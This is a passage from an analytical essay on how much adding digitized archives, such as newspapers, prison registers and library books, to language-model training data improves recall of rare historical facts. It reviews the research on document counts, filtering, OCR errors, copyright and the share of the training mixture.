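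- They replaced documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which were 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents in the stretch. Recall of the facts the model had originally learned there fell. But it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer.
- They replaced documents that mentioned either one, which were 17 to 44 percent of the total. This wiped out the learning completely.
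- They moved documents mentioning both from a later stretch into an earlier one. Recall of those facts rose earlier than it otherwise would have, though not to 100 percent.

Accuracy on other facts barely changed in any of these runs, so the effect was specific to the targeted facts. The result supports Kandpal and colleagues' causal claim but also limits it, because documents that name both the subject and the answer explain only part of the learning. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from earlier training data or from links the model makes across several documents.

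These experiments also provide little evidence about facts that are rare in the training data. They covered a few hundred training steps near the start, and a fact that a model learns that early is probably common. No one has yet tested an archive this way, though any group with the computing power to rerun part of OLMo's training could.

### The argument against enriching the corpus

Kandpal and colleagues argued that collecting more data would not help much with rare facts, because enlarging a corpus by a moderate factor, such as five, usually gives small gains in accuracy. If correct, this would undermine the case for archives. The BLOOM figures roughly explain the small gains, since accuracy rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in relevant documents, which is 10 points for each tenfold increase and about 7 for a fivefold one.

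They also expected more diverse data to help little. They ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents in each of their five corpora and compared the rankings. The correlations ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A question with few relevant documents in one corpus usually had few in the others, even though different teams had built them.

But the five corpora were less independent than this suggests. One was Wikipedia, and C4 and OpenWebText consisted of web pages. The Pile and the English part of ROOTS were mixtures. The Pile's 22 sources included books and court opinions, but also its own copy of Wikipedia and its own selections of web pages. All five corpora drew on text that was already digital and easy to obtain. Their similarity is a reason to expect little from a sixth corpus of the same kind, but not from archival records that nobody has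 scanned.

The choice of questions also matters. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question for which they found no relevant documents, reasoning that a count of zero probably meant a software error. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded questions about the facts that a new archive might add for the first time.

A rank correlation is also a poor detector of what an archive does. Take 10,000 questions and suppose an archive lifts the 100 most obscure of them to the middle of the ranking, leaving the rest in order. The standard formula is

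ρ = 1 − 6·Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the change in each question's rank and *n* is the number of questions. The 100 questions each move 4,900 places and the 4,900 they overtake each move 100, which gives ρ ≈ 0.985. The archive would have transformed the corpus's coverage of those 100 facts, and the two corpora would still look almost identical.

The objection still has some force in a different form. A bigger crawl multiplies the documents for facts that already have some, while an archive often adds a single document for a fact that had none. The editor's name, for example, may appear in only one letter. The model needs that document, but on Lu and Zhang's evidence it will usually not learn the fact from one document alone. Adding archives is therefore compatible with everything Kandpal and colleagues measured, provided that the developer also repeats the fact in training.

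Their alternative was a larger model, but they thought the size required was impractical. Accuracy on rare questions (fewer than 100 relevant documents) rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. They extended this line to estimate the size at which BLOOM would match people or a strong purpose-built system on those questions. The introduction gives one quadrillion parameters (10<sup>15</sup>), but the body of the paper gives more than one quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). Neither figure is usable as a forecast, because they differ by a factor of a thousand and the larger is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters.

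Better data can also substitute for size. Yandex's 2026 model has 80 billion parameters, about a third as many as its predecessor, yet it scored slightly higher on both of the company's Russian fact tests (67.9 percent against 65.9 on the harder one). It scored five points lower on the English TriviaQA, as one might expect from a smaller model whose makers concentrated on Russian.

### Where the useful pages went

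Unlike Kandpal and colleagues, Yandex also looked for particular useful documents and found out what had happened to them. Its engineers first compared a smaller model that could search the web with a larger one that could not. The smaller model did much better on short factual questions, and retrieved pages supported its correct answers. Since the facts were available online, the engineers asked whether the pages were missing from the training corpus or the model had failed to learn from them.

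They used search to collect pages that helped to answer their benchmark questions and checked, by training on those pages, that adding them did raise the scores. Then they looked each page up in two places, the raw text that Yandex had gathered and the corpus left after filtering. Among the top five useful pages that the search returned,

- 41 percent had never been in the raw text,
- 24 percent had been in the raw text and a filter had discarded them,
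- 35 percent had survived into the final corpus.

About two-thirds of the useful pages never reached the model. Yandex's filters removed 24 of the 59 pages it did collect, or about four in ten. A developer who assumed that the model had failed to learn a missing fact would usually have been working on the wrong problem.

The percentages are shares of pages rather than of the model's errors. A fact on a missing page may appear on another page that was included, and the 35 percent figure doesn't mean that the model failed to learn from 35 percent of the pages. These were also web pages that a search engine could find, on subjects that many people look up. For archives, the share never collected must be higher, because much of the material has no digital version. The split between the other two causes could differ too, because a filter that has learned to recognize good modern web pages may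 well reject OCR text with a misread word in every line.

To collect the pages it had missed, Yandex processed many more web addresses and doubled the size of its raw text. To investigate the filters that had discarded other pages, it used a large language model to label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two had similar overall scores but ranked documents very differently. Adding the documents that the larger classifier rated most highly to the training data gave the most consistent gains, so the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text.

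Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex ran fast, lenient filters first, so the larger classifier had to process only about 5 percent of the text. This cut the compute by more than a factor of ten and kept about 95 percent of the relevant documents. Someone negotiating with a developer over an archive could reasonably ask what share of the archive's pages survives each filter. This is easy to measure, and a low share would reveal the cause of a failure before anyone trained a model.

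Tracing individual pages is impractical when nobody can list the facts in question. Yandex used a coarser method, sorting its legal test questions and training documents by area of law and comparing the two. The web text leaned toward criminal and international law, while users more often asked practical questions, including ones about administrative law. When prompted with article numbers, the model reproduced the right provision of Russian law only 6 percent of the time. An archive could sort questions and corpus documents by province, decade and type of record in the same way.

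Yandex's engineers also found the third cause. When they put their factual pages into a much larger training mixture, longer runs did not produce the expected gains and sometimes scored below shorter ones. They concluded that, although no pages had been removed, each useful fact had become a smaller share of the training text. A model can therefore lose a fact that is still in its training data.

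### How well document counts predict recall

Newer work confirms that models recall frequent facts better, and gives reasons not to treat any particular count as the number of mentions a model needs. The models in *LMEnt* were trained only on English Wikipedia, with every mention of a person, place or thing labelled in advance for the researchers' use. The number of passages that mention the subject and the answer together predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly better than the other measures the researchers compared, including how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page.

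*LMEnt* also found that increasing a model's size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved recall of facts that appear in 100 or more passages but did little for rarer ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that size does help with rare facts, but their models were up to 176 times larger than *LMEnt*'s largest. The two results are compatible if small models have almost no capacity to spare for rare facts. A library that tests its newspapers on a small model to save money may therefore see no effect, even if a large model would have learned something from them.

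Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B, a mainly English model. They counted the documents in which each subject and answer appeared together. By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a right answer was 0.93. Because this probability is measured over groups of facts, the correlation overstates how well the count predicts whether the model will get any single fact right.

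To predict whether the model would recall a given fact, they chose a cut-off number of documents for each language, classing facts above it as recalled and those below it as not recalled. The best cut-offs ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic, with 108 for English. These cut-offs are poor estimates of how many documents a model needs. The English cut-off classified 82 percent of facts correctly, but the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have done nearly as well. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts that fell below the cut-off, and these account for nearly all of the errors. Recall was almost certain above the Arabic cut-off, but many facts needed far fewer documents.

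Liu and colleagues attribute most of the successes below the cut-off to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. The transferred facts were mostly of a few types with few possible answers, such as the continent of a country or the religion of a person, so the model may have guessed some of them. Neither transfer nor guessing is likely to help much with facts from an archive in another language. The editor of a provincial newspaper, for example, could have any of thousands of names, and the English part of the corpus probably doesn't mention him.

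Correct answers can mislead a diagnosis in the same way. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models recalled facts even though no training document mentioned the subject and answer together, apparently by guessing the most likely answer or drawing on related facts. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the source was in the corpus. The paper also cites evidence that models tend to learn which names occur together rather than how they are related. For example, a model may have learned that Hiemer, Streicher and *Der Giftpilz* belong together without learning which of the two men wrote the book.

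### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

The third cause has two forms. The model may not have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it for the question asked. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell these apart. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to do so, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

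The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it to continue. They also tried ending the passage with a direct question. The models answered eight times without reasoning first, and a fact counted as stored ("encoded" in the paper) if more than half of the gradable responses to either prompt were right. The researchers then tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two asked for the detail that came later in the passage, and two gave that detail and asked for the earlier one. For a passage about the Boardwalk club, a question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model had to pass all four questions to show that it could recall the fact.

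The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of all the facts. Storage differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, but recall often differed by more than 25 points. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

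Kandpal and colleagues, *LMEnt* and Liu and colleagues all scored answers to questions or prompts that came without the source passage, so some facts that seemed unlearned may have been stored. If so, adding documents is only one possible remedy. A developer could also work on the later stages of training, or a user could turn reasoning on. Badhe and colleagues list other ways a stored fact can fail to appear. For example, most chatbots choose each word at random from the most likely candidates, and the right name for an obscure person may not be among them.

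Calderon and colleagues' 95 percent figure for frontier models does not show that archives are unnecessary, because it covers only facts from Wikipedia. They chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it in training, and its facts are the ones a model is most likely to have seen repeatedly. The figure does not measure whether models have stored the contents of a prison register that has never been online.

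An outsider can also use this method on a commercial chatbot. A librarian can turn search off, paste in a newspaper column up to the editor's name and see whether the model supplies the name. The model may guess some names from the context, so the librarian should also try columns from a newspaper that nobody has digitized. If the model gives the right name for 20 percent of the digitized columns and 18 percent of the others, it is probably guessing.

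### Diagnosing one missing fact

With these methods, someone who has access to a developer's data can trace the editor of 1887 in order, starting with the cheapest check:

1. **Ask the question with search on.** If the model finds the right name on a web page, a digital text exists. If it doesn't, look for the name by hand in library catalogues and newspaper databases, which search engines often can't read. Failure here points to a source that nobody has digitized, or one that sits behind a licence.
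2. **Look for the fact in the raw text.** Search for the editor's name together with the newspaper's, not just for the web address, because another document may state the same fact.
3. **Look for it in the final corpus.** If it was in the raw text and has gone, find out which filter removed it and run that filter on a sample of similar documents.
4. **Count what remains and read some of it.** On Kandpal and colleagues' figures, only about a third of the documents that mention both names will state the answer.
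5. **Run the completion test.** If the model can finish the original passage but can't answer the question, it has stored the fact and the trouble is recall.

The search in steps 2 and 3 can return the wrong documents and miss the right ones. In *LMEnt*, the precision of a case-sensitive search for a subject's standard name fell to 84 percent as the researchers included more results. Precision fell to 27 percent when they ignored capitals and added alternative names, since "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal. It stayed above 97 percent when they searched by the labelled identifiers. In archives, searches also miss documents that contain the name, because of OCR errors and old spellings. A search that finds nothing should be repeated with likely misreadings of the name before anyone concludes that the text is absent.

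Searching only a sample of the corpus is also risky. Sindlinger and colleagues took up to 5.6 billion tokens of English text from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed writing. In preliminary experiments, they found only limited support in it for the facts in their benchmark, which are of the "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" type. A sample of that size will therefore usually contain nothing about the editor, even if the full corpus does.

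More sophisticated methods for finding the responsible documents are not obviously better than keyword ranking. Influence functions use a model's weights to estimate how much its output would change if it were retrained without a given document. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions by removing text and retraining. The highest-scoring documents were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact in question. Earlier studies that they review found that keyword ranking located documents stating a fact more reliably. Nadkarni and colleagues saw something similar when they removed documents to suppress learning on exam-style questions. In all six comparisons, accuracy fell more when they chose the documents by keyword ranking than when they used a neural search method.

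A library can't decide where to spend its money from a single traced fact. It should trace a random sample of the questions that the model got wrong and report the share for each cause, as Yandex did for pages. The margin of error on each share is up to 14 percentage points with 50 questions and up to 7 with 200. A sample of 200 is enough to tell whether most of the missing facts are in documents that haven't been scanned or in text that a filter removed.

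## How to get archives into machine-readable text, and whose archives are missing

If a traced sample shows that most of the missing facts are in documents nobody has scanned, somebody has to choose documents, photograph them, turn the images into text, correct the text, describe it, clear the rights and release it. Material drops out at every step, and the finished text file rarely shows where.

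### Selection and scanning

Most government paper never reaches an archive. The US National Archives (2026) runs records centres that store files for federal agencies. In 2023 these centres disposed of more than 1.5 million cubic feet of records and transferred about 52,000 cubic feet to the permanent collection, or about 29 cubic feet discarded for each one kept. Digitization cannot recover the discarded records.

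Archivists have scanned only a small part of what they keep. The National Archives holds 13.5 billion pieces of paper, and on 8 April 2026 its online catalogue had 500,406,333 digitized pages, or about 3.7 percent as many. The share of paper scanned is probably lower, because a piece of paper with writing on both sides can produce two digitized pages.

The National Archives is digitizing records faster. Its total rose from 205 million pages in October 2022 (Tudico, 2022) to about 275 million in April 2024 (Federal Times, *Ready set scan National Archives to digitize 500m records by 2026*, 2024), or about 47 million pages a year. It has since added about 113 million a year. But in 2024 it also took in 88,498 cubic feet of new analog records. At the 2,500 pages per cubic foot used in the agency's *Record Group Explorer*, that would be about 220 million pages if it were all paper, so the unscanned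 backlog is probably still growing.

By contrast, Norway's National Library has digitized almost all Norwegian books and about 85 percent of newspapers, and researchers have since trained models on the text. Money explains some of the difference, but so does the type of material. Books and newspapers are printed, and a national library can list them, while an archive holds unique typed and handwritten papers, often with no list below the level of the box. The Norwegian figures don't cover letters or court files, so they aren't the digitized share of all Norwegian historical records. Newspaper digitization is much further behind elsewhere. The Boston Public Library has digitized roughly three million of its tens of millions of microfilmed newspaper pages, or 15 percent at most.

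Whoever pays for scanning has a say in what gets scanned. As of 2022, partners such as Ancestry and FamilySearch had supplied more than 153 million of the pages in the National Archives catalogue, about three-quarters of the total. Both are genealogy services, with good reason to favour records that list many people by name over files on how an agency reached a decision.

AI companies now pay for some of this work too. In 2025 OpenAI gave $50 million to a group of research institutions that includes Oxford's Bodleian Library, according to an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* The Bodleian is digitizing rare texts and using AI to help transcribe them. OpenAI also approached the Boston Public Library, which made clear that anything it digitized would be for everyone. AI companies' interest in training data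 is helping to fund projects that librarians already wanted, such as scanning dozens of French-language newspapers that Canadian immigrants once read in New England. OpenAI and Microsoft have also made unrestricted gifts to Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which prepares library collections for AI developers. All of these libraries are large, are in rich countries and have their own scanning programmes.

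The nineteenth-century prison registers from Havana, which fill twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages, had no such programme behind them. Yaimara Izaguirre of the University of Havana photographed them page by page, in a country with power cuts that last for days. Sanjurjo, who leads the project with Izaguirre and two others, says that every page the AI model transcribes depends on her work. The British Library's Endangered Archives Programme supports the digitization.

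### From image to text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a page image into text. Older engines, such as the open-source Tesseract, recognize the shapes of characters. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, generate a transcription piece by piece, so the language patterns they learned in training affect the result. AI developers built many of the newer engines because they had run short of web text and wanted the text in scans and PDFs, as Chloë Farr explains in Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026).

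The usual measure of quality is the character error rate,

CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of characters that the software got wrong, left out and added, and *N* is the number of characters in a correct transcription. The word error rate applies the same formula to words.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared 17 systems on 175 pages from the files of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the pages are typewritten, and the scans come from badly degraded microfilm. The results for five of the systems were:

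| System | Type | Character errors, median page | Character errors, mean | Word errors, median page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialized vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| dots.mocr | Specialized vision-language model | 4.50% | 10.36% | 12.50% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
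| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

Qwen's mean is more than six times its median because it transcribed a few pages very badly. Some models skipped large parts of a page. Others began well and then repeated the same few characters until they reached their output limit, often after a long row of dots. Developers can catch many of these failures by checking for text that is far too short or too repetitive.

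Other errors barely affect the score. Where the researchers could write their own prompt, they instructed the model to preserve the original spelling and not to invent missing text. Some models still corrected misspellings, but inconsistently. Qwen corrected "avejas" but not "permamentes". Others added words that were not on the page, or replaced a word with one that fitted the sentence but changed its meaning. Surya often produced an English word when a Spanish one was hard to read.

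Traditional engines make more mistakes, but the mistakes are easier to see. DocTR and dots.mocr have almost the same mean character error, yet DocTR gets twice as many words wrong on the median page, probably because its errors are scattered across more words. A wrong letter usually produces a nonsense word, which is easier to notice than a plausible wrong word.

Small transcription errors can also end up in an AI system's answers. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that named a deposed Visigothic king as "Liuva 11" because OCR software had misread "Liuva II". On a page of 2,000 characters, those two mistakes would be an error rate of only 0.1 percent. The researchers tested 13 methods on modern Spanish scholarship about the Visigoths, which is easier to process than archival paper,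 and the best one got 1.3 percent of characters wrong. Handwriting is harder, and *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found error rates of 5 to 7 percent on English manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, though current models are probably better.

Errors matter most in names. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives, whose developers had machine transcripts of 19,504 documents, many handwritten. In pilot tests, transcripts by vision-language models were fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable on the names of people, organizations and places. This makes sense because the rest of a sentence often reveals a common word but gives few clues to a stranger's surname. The developers threw out transcripts that were mostly missing or unusable, on the principle that losing information is better than fabricating it.

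That is the right principle for training a model. If OCR garbles one in ten mentions of a name, a model trained on a hundred mentions loses little. If the name appears only once, a garbled reading loses the fact, and a plausible misreading is worse because it puts a false fact in its place.

The model that transcribed the Havana registers erred mostly by omission. Sanjurjo considers omissions harder to catch than inventions, because anyone who checks the page will notice an invented detail. That holds for a historian with the page open, but nobody checks for either error in a training corpus of billions of words. Omissions can also mislead a model trained on the text. If the transcription lacks the line that records a prisoner's death, the entry still looks complete, and the model may well predict that the man served his sentence.

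Sanjurjo's team has each page transcribed twice, separately. If each reading missed 5 percent of the marginal notes, and the misses were independent, only 0.25 percent would escape both. Two readings by similar models probably miss many of the same faint notes, so the real figure would be higher. The team also records its confidence in each field, such as age or offence, and separates what a reader saw on the page from what someone reconstructed from context. Few mass digitization projects could afford this for every page, but any could do it for a sample.

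### Newspapers

Newspaper pages are hard to convert to text because of their layout. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models were inconsistent on whole pages from the Boston Public Library and got worse as the pages became denser. The team therefore trained a small model to cut each page into separate articles, advertisements and headings, then ran OCR on each piece. This turned 1,473,635 pages, published between 1795 and 1930, into 83.1 million segments and 16.3 billion tokens. Generating that much text with commercial frontier models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000 at current prices, so the team ran a three-billion-parameter model, dots.mocr, on eight of its own graphics processors.

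The library gives the example of a funeral notice for Eva M. Hannan in the Springfield *Evening Union* of 28 December 1910. The older OCR text says the service was held at the house of "Clifford a eyo". The new text has "Clifford Prevost" and also recovers the clergyman's full name. Corrections like these matter for thinly documented topics because many of these people may appear nowhere else.

Some losses remain. On test pages, the cutting model found 91 percent of the segments that human annotators had marked. The software that puts the segments in reading order placed 81 percent of them in exactly the right position. The researchers also saw that many tables and headings came out unformatted. dots.mocr can fill in damaged text. In one advertisement it correctly restored "Storage-Rooms" from a few surviving letters, but the same ability produces errors. The same model got 4.5 percent of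 characters wrong on the median Uruguayan page, but that figure doesn't transfer to small pieces of printed English. The published comparison with Tesseract measures the amount of text and how neatly it splits into tokens, not the error rate.

### Automatic correction

One way to repair bad OCR is to ask a language model to correct the text without looking at the page again. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Quid est VERITAS?* cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 models cut the character error rate on nineteenth-century British newspapers by 54.5 percent. It also cites later multilingual studies with less consistent results. Gómez Rey and colleagues found that this kind of correction did not systematically improve the text and often damaged parts that had been right. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* notes that performance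 varies considerably with the language, the period and the type of error. The contest favours correct language over exact reproduction of the page, because its main purpose is to make archives easier to search.

Using a model to correct OCR text can make the text more accurate overall but also add believable errors. Suppose OCR garbles 100 of 1,000 names. The model restores 60 of them, turns the other 40 into plausible wrong names, and changes 18 of the 900 names that were right. The number of correct names rises from 900 to 942, and any standard score improves. But the text now has 58 believable false names instead of 100 obvious misreadings. A library that wants fewer invented answers should test the correction on a few hundred pages with hand-made transcriptions, counting errors in names, dates and numbers separately from those in ordinary words.

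Some corrections carry little risk. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) rejoined words split across lines and removed many page numbers and running heads from Harvard's Institutional Books collection of scanned books. This deleted less than 1 percent of the characters, and they published the original text alongside the new version. They corrected only books in the five most common languages in the collection, which left out those in Russian, Hebrew and Chinese.

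*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-trillion-token collection and a correction model, OCRonos, which is generally faithful to its source but can rewrite badly damaged text. To protect privacy, the researchers also replaced phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with realistic but fictitious ones. This is a reasonable precaution for modern documents, but it could put invented telephone numbers into a historical directory before any model trains on it.

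### Description

The notice of Eva Hannan's funeral gives the time as "yesterday at 2 o'clock". The date is in the newspaper's masthead and the library's catalogue, so a model's training data does not include the date if it has the notice alone. Kandpal and colleagues count a document as relevant to a question only if it mentions both the subject and the answer. Cutting a page into 56 pieces, the Boston average, can therefore leave a question with no relevant document even though every word of the page is in the corpus.

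Developers can fix this by writing the newspaper's name, place and date at the top of every segment before training. This takes almost no work when the catalogue has the information, but often it doesn't. Among the Harvard volumes, 32 percent had no usable publication date, partly because many are periodicals, and only 43 percent had any subject heading. Common Corpus stores the title, date and creator in separate fields from the text, so a developer who loads only the text field leaves them out.

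### Rights and privacy

Copyright excludes most twentieth-century text. In the United States it typically lasts 95 years, which is why the Boston newspapers stop at 1930. For authors elsewhere, Langlais and colleagues wait until 70 years after their death. Applying that rule requires the author's name and date of death, which many old books and most newspaper articles lack. For several collections, including the Spanish, Dutch, Italian, Polish, Czech and Serbian books, they instead kept only titles published before 1884. This cut-off is legally safe, but it ends the Polish collection 57 years before the Katyn massacre.

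Harvard relied on the rights records of HathiTrust, a digital library that keeps copies of the same scans. HathiTrust classed 983,510 volumes as free of copyright, but about a fifth of them (196,171) are free only in the United States, so a European developer might have to leave those out. Harvard also released the first version under a noncommercial licence, and while that applies, companies that sell chatbots can't simply use the text.

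Other records are missing because they are private or secret. The Uruguayan archive has more than three million pages, and the country's human rights institution approved 175 images for release after reviewers excluded sensitive personal information. In the United States, the National Archives' records centres hold more than 334,000 cubic feet of classified records. At 2,500 pages to the cubic foot, that is about 835 million pages, well above the number the agency has put online.

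The diary of "Setsuko S.", the Japanese schoolgirl whose words Gemini and ChatGPT invented, shows how several barriers can apply to one source. She was 16 and wrote it as homework. Such school diaries were common but publishers have seldom reprinted them, as Sand notes, and this one is in print only because her family paid for an edition in 2019. No library scanning its older holdings would come across it. If one did, copyright would probably stop it. Had she lived to 80, the 70-year rule would protect the diary until about 2078, and Sand's English translation would have its own copyright. Her family could give permission, but somebody would first have to know that the diary exists and ask.

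### What two large releases contain

Harvard's collection, Institutional Books 1.0, comes from scanning that Google began in 2006. Google's list has 1,075,899 volumes, of which Cargnelutti and colleagues could retrieve 1,004,977. They released 983,004, with 242 billion tokens of text, a little under 1 percent of the 30 trillion tokens on which Meta said it had trained a recent model.

Automatic detection finds "over 250" languages in the books, while the library's catalogue lists 241. The detected count is too high. Passage-level detection assigns 539 million tokens to Nigerian Pidgin and 537 million to Mozarabic, a medieval language of Spain that survives in few texts. These are almost certainly misidentified passages in better-known languages.

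Of the 729,604 volumes with a usable date, 89 percent were published between 1820 and 1919, and more than half between 1880 and 1919. Fewer than 900 are from before 1700, and about 3 percent are from 1930 or later.

Common Corpus is about eight times as large. Cultural heritage text, mostly books and newspapers, makes up 886 billion of its tokens, and the rest is mainly government documents, science and computer code. The languages divide as follows:

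| Language | Share of Institutional Books | Share of Common Corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| German | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| French | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Latin | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Russian | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Chinese | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Arabic | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Common Corpus contains 36 billion tokens of Latin, more than twice the total for Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Indonesian, Hindi, Korean, Persian, Turkish and Vietnamese combined. This is partly because Langlais and colleagues, by their account, took heritage material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, although their list also includes 12.6 billion tokens of newspapers from the National Library of New Zealand. Harvard's collection also has a technical problem with columns and non-Latin alphabets. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* lists better handling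 of both among the plans for the next version.

These collections do add material that web crawls lack. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2 percent of pages from the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a popular corpus of filtered web pages, overlapped with Common Corpus. The low overlap weakens Kandpal and colleagues' objection that one corpus covers much the same facts as another, which they based on corpora made largely of web text.

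### Which histories archives can add

The easiest histories to add are those printed in the nineteenth or early twentieth century in English, French or German. American newspapers supply 199 billion tokens of Common Corpus and French ones 111 billion, so a provincial election, a factory fire or a shopkeeper's bankruptcy has a fair chance of appearing there. Histories of immigrant communities that had their own press can also be added. Boston's release has nearly a million segments in Yiddish, though Gaber and colleagues' results suggest that these would do little for someone who asks in English. Scanning newspapers in a language doesn't guarantee that the language will make up much of a dataset. French accounts for only 76,217 segments of the Boston release, about as many as 1,350 average pages contain.

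Handwritten state records can be added, but this takes much more labour, and they cover people only as officials saw them. Sanjurjo's research concerns men such as Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower whom a court sentenced in 1836 to two hundred lashes and ten years in Melilla, in North Africa. The Havana registers give a prisoner's name, age, legal status, alleged offence and fate, but not his motives. They mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. When Sanjurjo's team asked models to write biographies from the registers, the results kept turning into stories of adversity, striving and redemption, even after the team tried to prevent this through prompting. It isn't clear that adding more pages of the same registers would stop models from inventing redemption.

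Digitization can't reach records that officials destroyed, and it can reach private, secret or copyrighted ones only if someone with the authority to do so releases them. Langlais and colleagues also built a filter for harmful language in old texts, and a developer who applies it strictly could remove sources on persecution, such as the propaganda and hostile press coverage that historians of racism study.

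The largest gap is in places whose libraries and archives have no part in these releases. None of the 50 languages with the most text in Common Corpus is native to sub-Saharan Africa, and the corpus has 0.3 billion tokens of Arabic books. A model trained on such collections will learn about colonial Africa mainly from what Europeans and Americans published, and may answer more fluently from their perspective. Narrowing this gap would not take much text. Basque, the fiftieth language, has about 350 million tokens. A release as large as Boston's newspapers in any lower-ranked language would contain more than 40 times as much text as Common Corpus now has in that language.

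## How to add archival text to the training mixture, and what it has changed

Once an archive exists as clean text, a developer has to decide whether to train a new model on it or continue training an existing one, how much of the training to give it, and how many times to repeat it. The last two decisions are tied together, because the archive's share of a training run is

share = (tokens in the archive × number of passes) / (tokens in the whole run),

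where one pass means going through the whole archive once.

### Starting point, share and passes

The main training run of Yandex's 2026 model used 17.5 trillion tokens. Even very large collections are small next to that.

| Collection | Tokens | Share of the run after one pass | Passes needed for a 5% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A provincial newspaper (invented example) | 0.5 billion | 0.003% | 1,750 |
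| Boston Public Library newspapers | 16.3 billion | 0.09% | 54 |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 242 billion | 1.4% | 3.6 |
| Heritage text in Common Corpus | 886 billion | 5.1% | 1 |

So Harvard's release of nearly a million volumes would come to 1.4 percent of one run. Repetition can raise the share of a collection that size, but it can't do much for a provincial newspaper. In the Llama experiment described earlier, recall of facts peaked after three to five passes over the same text and then collapsed. Yandex likewise found that extra passes did not bring back facts that a larger mixture had diluted. (Rewriting the same facts in new words is a different matter, and works better.)

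The alternative is continued pretraining. The run is much shorter, so even a modest archive can make up most of it, and it costs a fraction of the price. An early test was discouraging. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) describes experiments on T5, a Google model trained mostly on web text. Further training on English Wikipedia, which contains the answers to the test questions, barely changed T5's closed-book scores. Training from scratch on Wikipedia alone gave much worse scores, probably because Wikipedia is too small. Scores did improve significantly when the model had to fill in hidden names and dates rather than random stretches of text.

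Results from continued pretraining don't necessarily carry over to training from scratch. Yandex developed its methods for preparing factual text while continuing to train an existing Chinese model, Qwen3. Several of them stopped helping when the company trained a model from scratch, a much longer run, and it had to revise them. A library that runs a cheap pilot by continued pretraining should be careful about promising the same gain to a developer who is training a new model.

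Nobody seems to know what share of the training mixture an archive should have. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained only on old text, 98 percent of it from one collection, and lists the untested proportions among the study's limitations. Finding a good share by trial also requires a reliable way to compare the trial models. When Yandex was choosing its training settings, it ranked trial models by their loss on held-out training documents and by their average benchmark score. The two rankings agreed only 42 percent of the time, but agreement rose to 87 percent when the loss was measured on selected web documents instead. For an archive, I expect the safest test to be questions that testers write from it.

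### Norway's National Library

The most direct evidence comes from Norway. In late 2023, organizations representing Norwegian rights holders asked the government for compensation if developers trained models on their works. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much such works improve a model, and the library and two universities set up the Mímir project. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

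The team assembled two corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words of web text, computer code, Wikipedia, government documents and out-of-copyright books and newspapers. The extended corpus had 82 billion words and included books and newspapers still under publishers' control. On these the team trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each:

- Four core models, two per corpus. One of each pair started from random weights and the other from Mistral 7B, an existing open model trained mainly on English. All four trained for 64,000 steps of about 4 million tokens, which meant roughly three passes over the base corpus or two over the extended one.
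- Nine subset models. Each took the from-scratch base model and trained it for another 10,000 steps on one kind of publishers' text, such as newspapers or fiction.
- Four versions of the core models with further training on about 5,000 instructions.

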